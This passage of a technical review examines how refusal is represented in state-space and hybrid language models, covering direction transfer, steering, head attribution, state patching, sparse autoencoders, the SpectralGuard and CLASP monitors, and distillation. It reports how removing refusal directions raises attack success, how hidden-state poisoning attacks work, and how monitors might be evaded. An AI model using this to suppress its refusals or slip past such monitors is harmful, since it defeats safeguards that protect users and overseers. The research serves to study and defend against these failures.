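The strongest pair of directions is a and b, and the rotation R maps a to b. This holds whatever a and b represent. One model could separate the prompts by harm and the other by phrasing that harmful prompts share, and R would still match the two directions.

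The fitted rotations matched this calculation. The carried direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction and 1.00 with that of RWKV-6. Removing it was therefore almost the same as removing the native direction, which explains why the two results, 44.0 and 41.5 per cent, are so close. When the researchers fitted the rotation without first rescaling the coordinates, the cosine with Falcon-Mamba's direction was only 0.68 for the direction carried from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and removing either had little effect.

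For RWKV-6 and Zamba2, the source direction came from Llama's residual stream, where Bosco and Srinivasan say refusal directions are unreliable. Once transferred, it still matched RWKV-6's own write-site direction almost exactly. The fit between prompts could produce that match even if the source direction steered Llama poorly.

About 250 prompts are also very few for fitting the rotation R. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the prompts can determine what R does in at most about 250 of them, which leaves it arbitrary in the rest.

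### The mismatched-pair and held-out-category controls

The researchers anticipated some of these doubts. In one control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, matching Llama's activation for one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's activation for another. A harm probe carried over from Llama then scored an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 1.00 for correct pairs. This shows that the pairing matters, but random mismatching pairs many harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it destroys the split between harmful and harmless prompts as well as any finer correspondence. A more informative control would pair each prompt with a different one from the same category. If the probe still scored near 1.00, the rotation would need only the split. The researchers do not report such a test.

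Bosco and Srinivasan ran another control using the eight categories of XSTest, a collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. They fitted the rotation and the probes on seven categories and tested them on the eighth. The carried probe did well on nearly all of the categories, and its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. In the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe fell to 0.78 and the carried one to 0.75. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a map which had merely found the target's own refusal direction could not have reproduced the target's pattern of easy and hard categories.

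That argument does not work, because both probes read Falcon-Mamba's activations. If the carried probe points almost the same way as the native one, it will fail on the same categories. We would expect such close tracking from a map that had found the target's own direction. The control does show that the harm direction applies to kinds of harm absent from the fitting, which rules out a map that had memorised particular prompts.

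A rotation can map any single direction onto any other, but it can match several at once only if the angles between them are the same in both models. In the study, the refusal and role-play directions have a cosine of 0.65 in Llama's residual stream and −0.30 at Falcon-Mamba's layer output, so no rotation can take both of Llama's directions to their counterparts in Falcon-Mamba. The comparison is rough because rescaling the coordinates also changes angles, but it suggests that the two spaces differ by more than a rotation.

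The best evidence that the models share something finer than a split between harmful and harmless prompts comes from a test with few labels. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba either to compute a harm direction directly or to fit a ridge map that transferred Llama's direction to Falcon-Mamba. They then tested both directions on an unseen category of harm. With 64 prompts, the transferred direction had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the direct one. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the transferred direction detected 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8 per cent for the direct one.

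The formula for the ridge map helps to explain the gain. The carried direction is a weighted sum of the target's activations,

W r = c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + … + c_k x_k

where W is the map, r is Llama's refusal direction, each x is Falcon-Mamba's activation for one prompt, and the weights c depend on Llama's activations for the same prompts. The direct method gives every harmful prompt the same weight. The carried direction can therefore use Llama's finer distinctions among the prompts, and these distinctions evidently help in Falcon-Mamba. Some of the gain may come from the weighting method itself, however, because the researchers compared it with a plain difference of averages and not with a probe trained on the same labels.

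### A rotation fitted on neutral text

Fitting the map on neutral text would make the test much stronger. Researchers would run both models on ordinary sentences, such as encyclopedia text, and fit the rotation without any refusal data, so the fitting would not favour a match between the two refusal directions. They would then use the rotation to carry the refusal direction from one model to the other. If removing the carried direction still raised attack success well above a random control, refusal would have to occupy a similar position relative to the rest of what the two models represent.

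Several studies have the necessary designs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 neutral texts and uses them to transfer steering directions, including one for declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) is closer, since it transfers refusal-suppressing directions between models using maps not trained on refusal data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others, with a shuffled rotation as a control.

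Results between Transformers are encouraging. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal vector carried between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 has the same effect as the native one. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the researchers fitted the map using only the matrices that convert activations into token scores, without any examples of behaviour. Steering vectors from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in the 8-billion model when transferred through this map. But models in one family usually share much of their training, which makes this an easier case than transfer between Llama and Falcon-Mamba.

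A failure would be harder to interpret if the map had been fitted on neutral text. Encyclopedia sentences may vary too little in harmfulness to determine the rotation in the part of the space that matters for refusal. Researchers could check for this before steering by measuring how well the map predicts the target model's activations on harmful prompts.

### Shared safety data

Even a successful neutral test would not show why the models share a refusal direction. Developers of open models often train on the same public instruction datasets or on answers generated by the same few chatbots. Llama, Falcon-Mamba and Zamba2 might therefore have learned the direction from similar refusals, regardless of architecture. The preprint does not compare their training data.

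Training two architectures on each of two different refusal datasets would separate the explanations. If models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture, data would be the better explanation. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses similar controls to study a different question. It uses matched sets of four prompts and a controlled training procedure to separate refusal from prompt content and training history. It finds that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share a commitment to decline, which the model then makes specific to the type of refusal.

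Codestral Mamba shows how much the refusal direction depends on refusal training. A probe on the layer outputs of this Mamba-2 code model separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, and the AUROC exceeds 0.95 in 61 of its 64 layers. Yet the model seldom refuses, and adding its "refusal direction" never produced refusals at any strength that left the text coherent. The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not always a refusal direction, and a harm probe that transfers perfectly between two models does not prove that both refuse. In Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, the evidence connecting the direction to refusal comes from the removal experiments.

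### Untested models, a weak defence and no individual heads

The removal tests used only one checkpoint each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2-7B. The researchers repeated the tests with different prompts and random directions, but that cannot show whether another training run would give the same result. They also tried the gate's steering on a smaller Zamba2 with 2.7 billion parameters. Steering at the Mamba outputs lowered attack success from 98.3 to 81.7 per cent, but they found no useful strength for steering at the attention outputs. The study includes no pure Mamba-2 model with strong refusal training and no Gated DeltaNet hybrid, so it does not cover the Qwen designs or Nemotron's combination of Mamba-2 with mixture-of-experts layers.

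As a defence, the gate is no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe detects harm. In a direct comparison, both methods stopped all the attacks. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the gate refused 46.3 per cent, the fixed rule 47.5 per cent and the unprotected model 32.5 per cent. Most of the gate's results come from 64-token replies. At 256 tokens, only about a tenth of Falcon-Mamba's steered replies to prefix injection were coherent, and no steering strength that the researchers tried produced replies that were both safe and readable. On Mistral, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent. The gate is more useful as a test of where refusal can be steered, which is how Bosco and Srinivasan present it.

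The interventions also acted on layer outputs, so they did not show what the recurrent state stores. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows that researchers can edit the state directly. Changing the residual stream and the state together made a Mamba-2 model report a chosen target in 333 of 335 trials and Nemotron 3.5 in all 621. Editing the state alone also produced the effect. The same kind of edit on harmful requests could show whether the state carries a classification of the request as harmful through to the reply.

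The study also does not attribute refusal to individual heads or channels, so it cannot show whether an SSM has counterparts to the safety heads found with Ships. Work on Transformers has gone further. Early experiments in *Refusal mechanisms* induced refusal of harmless requests in Llama-2-7b-chat by patching a small set of heads. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) selects heads by their causal effect on whole replies, which steers better than selecting them with probes. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* traces refusal steering to between 28 and 48 per cent of the attention and MLP components that precede the point of steering, so a few heads would not account for it.

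*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that refusal vectors in Transformers take effect mainly through the attention layers after the point where the vector is added. Falcon-Mamba has no attention layers, yet steering still works on it. Some other component must respond to the vector, and researchers could look for it by steering the model while freezing the later blocks' convolutions, state updates and gates one at a time.

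## Adapting interpretability and safety methods

Bosco and Srinivasan could run the same refusal tests on Transformers, SSMs and a hybrid because their methods need only a layer output that a researcher can read and change. Other methods need something only attention provides. The table shows what has to change for each method when recurrent layers replace attention.

| Method | Where it acts in a Transformer | Where it acts in a recurrent layer | What has to change |
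|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | residual stream or layer output | the same places | retrain for each model |
| Steering and removal of directions | residual stream or layer output | the same places, or the recurrent state | re-estimate direction and strength |
| Activation patching | activations at chosen tokens | the same, plus the recurrent state | save and copy the state |
| Head attribution | attention heads | Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet heads, or groups of Mamba-1 channels | choose a unit and a way to alter it |
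| Attention maps | softmax weights | weights implied by the update rule | compute the weights and allow for negative ones |
| Sparse autoencoders | residual stream | the same place, or the recurrent state | give features the shape of a state update |
| Deleting one token from memory | key-value cache | no counterpart | rerun the text without the token |

### Head attribution

The scores that rank attention heads would work on almost any unit that a researcher can switch off. *SafeSeek* (2026), a study of safety circuits, writes Ships as the average fall in the probability of refusal when a head is missing:

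Ships(h) = average of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal without h))

The score is averaged over a set of harmful prompts. Zhou and colleagues' original score counted any change in the output. This version counts only drops in refusal, which fits the question better, though a model that has broken down also refuses less. Neither formula includes an attention term. This version gives a score of zero to heads that suppress refusal, so a search for those would need the plain difference.

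The unit is harder to choose. The choice is easiest for Gated DeltaNet, because each head has its own state matrix. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 16 such heads in each of its 18 Gated DeltaNet layers, or 288 in all. Mamba-2 heads are also natural units, and Jiang and Zhang have already silenced them in sets.

Mamba-1 has no obvious equivalent of an attention head. Its smallest unit is the channel, and testing Falcon Mamba's channels one at a time would take one GPU about 50 years at the rate Zhou and colleagues estimated for Llama-2's heads. Grouping channels by fading rate, as Endy and colleagues did, makes the search practical. But training did not form these groups, so random groups of the same size are an essential control.

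The method of altering a head does not carry over directly either. Zhou and colleagues' more damaging alteration flattened attention by making the queries or keys tiny. This works because the softmax forces the weights to add up to one. A Mamba-2 head has no softmax, so making C_t tiny shrinks the output to almost nothing. This is the weaker of their two alterations, so a null result would be little evidence about the stronger one.

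To flatten a Mamba-2 head properly, a researcher could replace its weights on earlier inputs with their average:

y_t = ᾱ_t (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_t)

where ᾱ_t is the mean of the weights α_{t,1} to α_{t,t}. This needs the full table of weights, which is slow to compute but manageable for short prompts.

No published study appears to have ranked Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet heads by their effect on refusal, and defences that depend on such a ranking also appear untested on these architectures. Huang and colleagues spread refusal over more attention heads by switching off random heads during training, and the same method could be applied to Mamba-2 heads. In a hybrid model, the training should probably switch off both kinds of head, since switching off only attention heads would allow refusal to concentrate in the recurrent layers.

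### Attention maps

Hidden attention matrices can serve as attention maps for Mamba. One can derive a similar map for Gated DeltaNet by expanding its update. If q_t is the query that reads the state at token t, the weight on the value from token s is

w_{t,s} = β_s q_tᵀ M_t M_{t−1} … M_{s+1} k_s

M_j = α_j (I − β_j k_j k_jᵀ)

Each M_j decays the state and partly erases whatever the model had stored under the key k_j, so the map would show when a later token overwrites what an earlier one stored. A decay rate alone would not show this.

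Mamba's hidden attention weights can be negative, and a large weight on a tiny input contributes little. LaTIM breaks the outputs of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 layers into contributions from individual tokens. MambaLRP works backwards from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs, with special rules for parts of the Mamba block where the standard procedure gives unreliable results.

In a hybrid model, a map of the attention layers shows which tokens a head attends to, but not why. In the hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied, the recurrent layers build the query, so an analyst who saw a head attend to the wrong rule would have to search those layers for the cause.

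### Patching the state

*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) uses patching to study refusal in Llama3-8B models, which are Transformers. These models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than transformed versions with the same meaning. The researchers ran each request in both forms and copied selected early MLP and middle attention activations from the plain run into the transformed one. Attack success on the transformed requests fell by 50 to 60 percentage points.

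The same experiment on Mamba would also require copying the layer's recurrent state and the few recent inputs that its convolution keeps. Replacing only the layer's output at one token leaves these unchanged, so at the next token the layer continues from what it stored about the original prompt. Patching one token's output in a Transformer also leaves that layer's cache unchanged, but a researcher can replace the cache's entries one by one. The recurrent state has the advantage of a fixed size, so in a pure SSM the two prompts can differ in length.

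Fast Mamba code makes the state hard to access. It combines the fading of the old state, the state update and the readout in one GPU operation and avoids storing the values in between (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024, *The Mamba in the Llama*), so software that intercepts a layer's input and output does not capture the states. Storing them all would also take a lot of memory. Falcon Mamba's state takes about 17 megabytes at 16 bits per number, so a copy after each of 4,000 tokens would fill 67 gigabytes.

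The simplest solution is to process the prompt one token at a time and save the state only where the experiment needs it. Wang and colleagues wrote faster code that returns the state at chosen tokens, because their method of speeding up generation sometimes has to go back to an earlier point in the text. Another option is to recompute the hidden quantities from values that are still visible, as Bonetto (2026) did for the step size in *SpectralGuard*. The step size has its own projection in Mamba-1 but is part of a larger projection in Zamba2's Mamba-2 layers, so the code for one model does not work on the other.

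Some implementations, including Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet code, also overwrite the state as they run. A researcher comparing several interventions with such code has to copy the state before each one, or the first intervention will contaminate the next.

### Probes and steering

Probes and steering vectors need the least new tooling, but researchers have to recompute the direction and choose the depth again for each model. Write sites are a sensible starting point, with the steering strength matched to the size of the activations there.

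A probe also needs testing on the kinds of text it will be used on. The Llama3-8B experiment trained harm probes on plain requests and applied them unchanged to the transformed versions. In layers 16 to 20, the probes detected harm in plain text almost perfectly, but the transformed requests engaged the model's safety pathway less strongly. An SSM monitor could have the same weakness even if it scored well on plain English prompts.

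Methods that assign separate roles to attention and MLPs take more thought to adapt. Weng and colleagues' diagnostic tool, Sentinel, combines a score for harm recognition in attention outputs with a score for refusal writing in MLP outputs to decide whether to add a safety reminder before the model replies. In a hybrid with MLPs, the refusal score could still come from the MLP outputs, but the recognition score would probably have to include the recurrent layers. The original Mamba has no separate MLP, so Sentinel would need a different division of the block.

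### WriteSAE

Ordinary sparse autoencoders can describe the residual stream of an SSM, but their features are vectors, and a Gated DeltaNet layer stores a matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a preprint from May, introduced an autoencoder whose features have the same shape as an update to that matrix.

Each token adds a write of the form β_t k_t v_tᵀ to the state. This is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. WriteSAE approximates the state S, after subtracting its average M, as a sum of a few learned matrices of the same kind:

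S − M ≈ a_1 v_1 w_1ᵀ + a_2 v_2 w_2ᵀ + …

Young calls each product v_i w_iᵀ an atom. Its strength is a_i, which is zero for most atoms in any one state. Each state here has 16,384 entries, but an atom needs only 256 numbers. Training uses the accumulated state, while the main test is whether an atom can replace a single write.

The main model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Young ran on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each. At a token where the autoencoder detects an atom, the test removes the model's own write, inserts the strongest atom and lets the model continue. It then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unaltered model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One control deletes the write without replacing it, and the other inserts a random atom of the same strength.

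The learned atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom. The result held across the 15 heads Young could test in that layer, where atoms did less damage than deletion 83 to 93 per cent of the time.

Outperforming deletion is a modest standard, however. When Young deleted the writes at every position where the best-aligned class of atoms fired, prediction loss on 20 passages rose by only 0.005 bits per token. Random writes of matching size raised it by 0.226 bits. Missing writes did much less harm than wrong ones, which resembles the difference between shrinking and flattening attention heads in Llama-2. This suggests testing both kinds of alteration to the state in refusal experiments.

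The special shape of the atoms did not help much in the main model either. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state and extracted the best rank-one matrix from each feature. These matrices beat deletion 91.36 per cent of the time at the main head, compared with 91.25 per cent for WriteSAE. In Mamba-2, however, a version of WriteSAE adapted to that model's updates did better, at 82.85 per cent against 76.30.

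Young also derived a formula for how a small addition to the state changes the logit of a later token:

change in logit ≈ G · (w · q_t) · (v · u)

G is the fraction of the addition that survives until token t, w · q_t measures how strongly the query reads it, and v · u measures how well its content matches the output vector u of the token in question. The formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in measured effects for eight atoms. In a broader test of 2,000 single edits, it predicted the direction of the change 84.6 per cent of the time but explained only 6 per cent of the variation in its size.

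To steer the model, Young used the formula to choose what to write into three consecutive states at three times the usual strength. Target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third. Across all four groups of targets, the rate rose only from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent of 1,200 trials, which means all the successes came from this group. Paulo and colleagues had already added steering vectors to recurrent states in 2024, although Young describes the later experiment as the first to steer the memory in a recurrent layer.

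The method worked less consistently on other models:

| Model | Atom beats deletion | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% | steering worked for one group of targets |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | amplifying some atoms cut line breaks by a third |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 88.1% | steering had no effect in 3,600 trials |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 45.3% | no advantage over an ordinary autoencoder |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen failed the replacement test even though its autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature can replace what the model writes.

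The atoms that Young describes respond to list delimiters, proper nouns and factual passages, and the main experiments do not test refusal. A safety version of the experiments would train on the states of a chat model, look for atoms that fire on harmful requests, erase them and count refusals. The researcher should then repeat the procedure with a new random seed. Fewer than 1 per cent of atoms reappeared when Young changed the seed, so a "refusal atom" from one run could easily be absent from the next.

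### Monitoring memory with SpectralGuard

Some inputs can make Mamba models lose earlier context, as *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) shows. A defender might therefore want to monitor how well the state is keeping its contents. SpectralGuard, which Bonetto published in March 2026, does this by tracking the spectral radius of the matrix that fades the state. For Mamba, this is simply

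ρ_t = the largest value of exp(Δ_t a_i)

where the a_i are the entries of A. It is the fraction of the slowest-fading part of the state that survives token t.

If no token keeps more than a fraction ρ, then at most ρⁿ of the original state remains after n tokens. Bonetto turns this into a limit on memory, which in simplified form is

H ≤ log K / log(1/ρ)

H is the number of tokens for which old content stays detectable, and K is the factor by which that content can shrink before newer content masks it. A low ρ guarantees that old content is forgotten, but content can also be forgotten when ρ is high, because one slowly decaying entry can keep ρ high while all the others fade.

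Bonetto puts the limit at 1.17 million tokens for a ρ of 0.98, but this does not follow from the formula. With the values used in the paper's examples, the formula gives about 620 tokens. The reported collapse "from millions of tokens to mere dozens" is therefore much exaggerated, although lowering ρ does reduce the limit.

The experiments partly support the link with memory. On a recall task in Mamba-130M, accuracy was above 80 per cent when ρ was at least 0.95 and below 30 per cent when it was under 0.85. When Bonetto capped ρ at 0.99 in a single layer, accuracy fell from 100 to 2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with good recall at a natural ρ of 0.95. The cap may have disrupted the model in other ways, and the experiment had no control intervention of similar size.

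Bonetto's main detection tests used 250 normal and 250 adversarial prompts per model. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of adversarial prompts caught, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Detector and test | Model | F1 | False alarms on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Mamba-130M | 0.619 | 67.2% |
| One layer | Mamba-1.4B | 0.591 | 67.2% |
| One layer | Mamba-2.8B | 0.650 | 72.4% |
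| All layers | Mamba-130M | 0.961 | 6.0% |
| All layers, against prompts built to evade it | Mamba-130M | 0.842 | 10.0% |
| Transfer to a hybrid | Zamba2-2.7B | 0.891 | not reported |

A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.667 on a balanced set, so the one-layer version did worse than that at all three sizes. The version that reads all 24 layers did much better, but it is a classifier trained on several statistics from each layer, and it may have learned something other than memory loss. The adversarial prompts in the main tests were texts with shuffled words, while the normal ones came from Wikipedia. In the one-layer test on Mamba-130M, the average ρ was no lower for adversarial prompts (0.9090) than for normal ones (0.9086), so the classifier could be recognising scrambled language. Shuffled texts that leave memory intact would be a useful control.

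Thresholds also vary greatly between models. Normal prompts had an average ρ of about 0.91 in Mamba-130M and 0.29 in Zamba2, so an ordinary prompt in Zamba2 would typically set off SpectralGuard's alarm at its default threshold of 0.30. Bonetto suggests that attention handles much of the long-range memory in the hybrid, so the Mamba layers can forget faster.

The evidence supports neither half of Bonetto's conclusion that spectral monitoring is "both necessary and sufficient" for defence. The proof of sufficiency assumes the main point in dispute, that every effective attack on memory lowers ρ below the threshold. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack might corrupt particular parts of the state and leave ρ unchanged. The claim of necessity rests on a theorem that every detector that sees only the model's output can be evaded by some input. Even if the theorem holds, it does not show that a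 defender must track ρ in particular.

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) uses a different internal signal, the outputs of Mamba's blocks, to classify individual tokens as malicious or not. The classifier runs separately from the model it protects and processes 1,032 tokens per second in under 4 gigabytes of GPU memory. For comparison, SpectralGuard slows generation by about 15 per cent.

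Both tools detect damage to memory, so they could miss harmful requests in ordinary language, which may do no such damage. Bosco and Srinivasan's result with a frozen step size also suggests that short refusals depend little on control over how fast memory fades. A memory monitor would be more useful when refusal depends on a rule much earlier in the text. Comparing the monitor's alarms with the model's failures to apply such rules would test this directly.

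### Converting a Transformer into a Mamba model

Developers can also convert a trained Transformer into a Mamba model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. This matters for refusal because the student has Mamba layers in place of the teacher's attention layers but keeps much of the rest.

The 2024 recipe by Wang and colleagues starts from chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The April 2026 recipe by Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, in *Attention to Mamba*, starts from Pythia-1B, which has had no chat training. They found that an error had kept the fading rates from training properly, and replaced all the original results in a corrected version.

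| Part of the Transformer | Wang and colleagues | Moudgil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | copied, frozen in the first stage, then trained | copied, frozen in the first stage, then trained |
| Query, key and value weights | reused to compute C, B and x | reused, with a learned transformation of queries and keys |
| Softmax | removed | approximated by the learned transformation |
| Fading of the state | new | new, starting from no fading |
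| Attention layers | half, a quarter, an eighth or none kept | none kept |

Wang and colleagues use attention weights to initialize Mamba layers, based on the correspondence between linear attention and SSMs. A student that kept half its attention layers scored 6.69 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, when its Mamba layers started from these weights, compared with 1.04 when they started from random ones. The student first learns from the teacher's answers, then trains on ordinary instruction data, and then on preferred and rejected answers.

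Quality falls as attention layers are removed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.00 on MT-Bench, and the students with half, a quarter and an eighth of the attention layers scored 7.35, 6.86 and 6.46. A Mamba-2 student with no attention scored 5.64.

Moudgil and colleagues remove all attention, but do so more gradually. They first train a function φ so that φ(q) · φ(k) can replace the exponential in the softmax, matching each layer's output to the teacher's. They then use the result to initialise a Mamba-2 layer, whose convolution and gate have no effect at first, and train everything except the embeddings. The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, it scored 32.7 per cent, compared with the teacher's 42.1. They attribute this gap to weaker recall, since the missing word has usually appeared earlier in the passage.

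Neither paper's main benchmarks measure refusal, and no other published work appears to compare refusal before and after conversion. Refusal might survive fairly well, because both recipes initially keep the MLPs unchanged, and MLPs produce most of the refusal in the Transformers that Weng and colleagues studied. But later stages retrain the MLPs, and instruction data with few refusals could weaken refusal in any architecture.

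A good test would convert Llama-3-8B-Instruct into students that keep different amounts of attention. Researchers would measure attack success and refusals of harmless requests after every stage of the conversion. They would include long prompts with a rule near the start, where weaker recall should do the most harm. As a control, they would train the unconverted teacher on the same data. If a student then refused fewer harmful requests than the control, the conversion would be the likely cause. The experiment is feasible, since Wang and colleagues produced each hybrid in less than five days on eight GPUs.

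Distillation would also avoid the problem of comparing directions between separately trained models. After the first stage, the frozen MLPs still take inputs and produce outputs in the teacher's coordinates, so the teacher's refusal direction should work in the student without a fitted rotation. Researchers could test this by removing that direction from the student, then measure how far the student's own refusal direction drifts during later training.

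The same models would allow a direct test of whether the safety heads move. Wang and colleagues initialize each new Mamba head with the weights of one attention head. Researchers could rank the teacher's heads with Ships, then alter the top-ranked heads and the corresponding Mamba heads in the student. If refusals fell in both models, the safety function would have stayed in the corresponding heads. If they fell only in the teacher, a new search of the student could show which components now support refusal.

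If a student model has lost its teacher's refusal behavior, the transplant method of Zong and colleagues could help find the reason. Copying the teacher's original MLPs back into the finished student would restore refusal if later training had damaged those MLPs. If refusal did not return, the recurrent layers would be the most likely cause, though the old MLPs might also no longer work with the retrained layers around them.

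Such a test would show what happens to refusal when a developer converts a model. If the student's mechanism matched its teacher's, the student could have inherited it, so the result would not show where refusal develops in an SSM trained from scratch.
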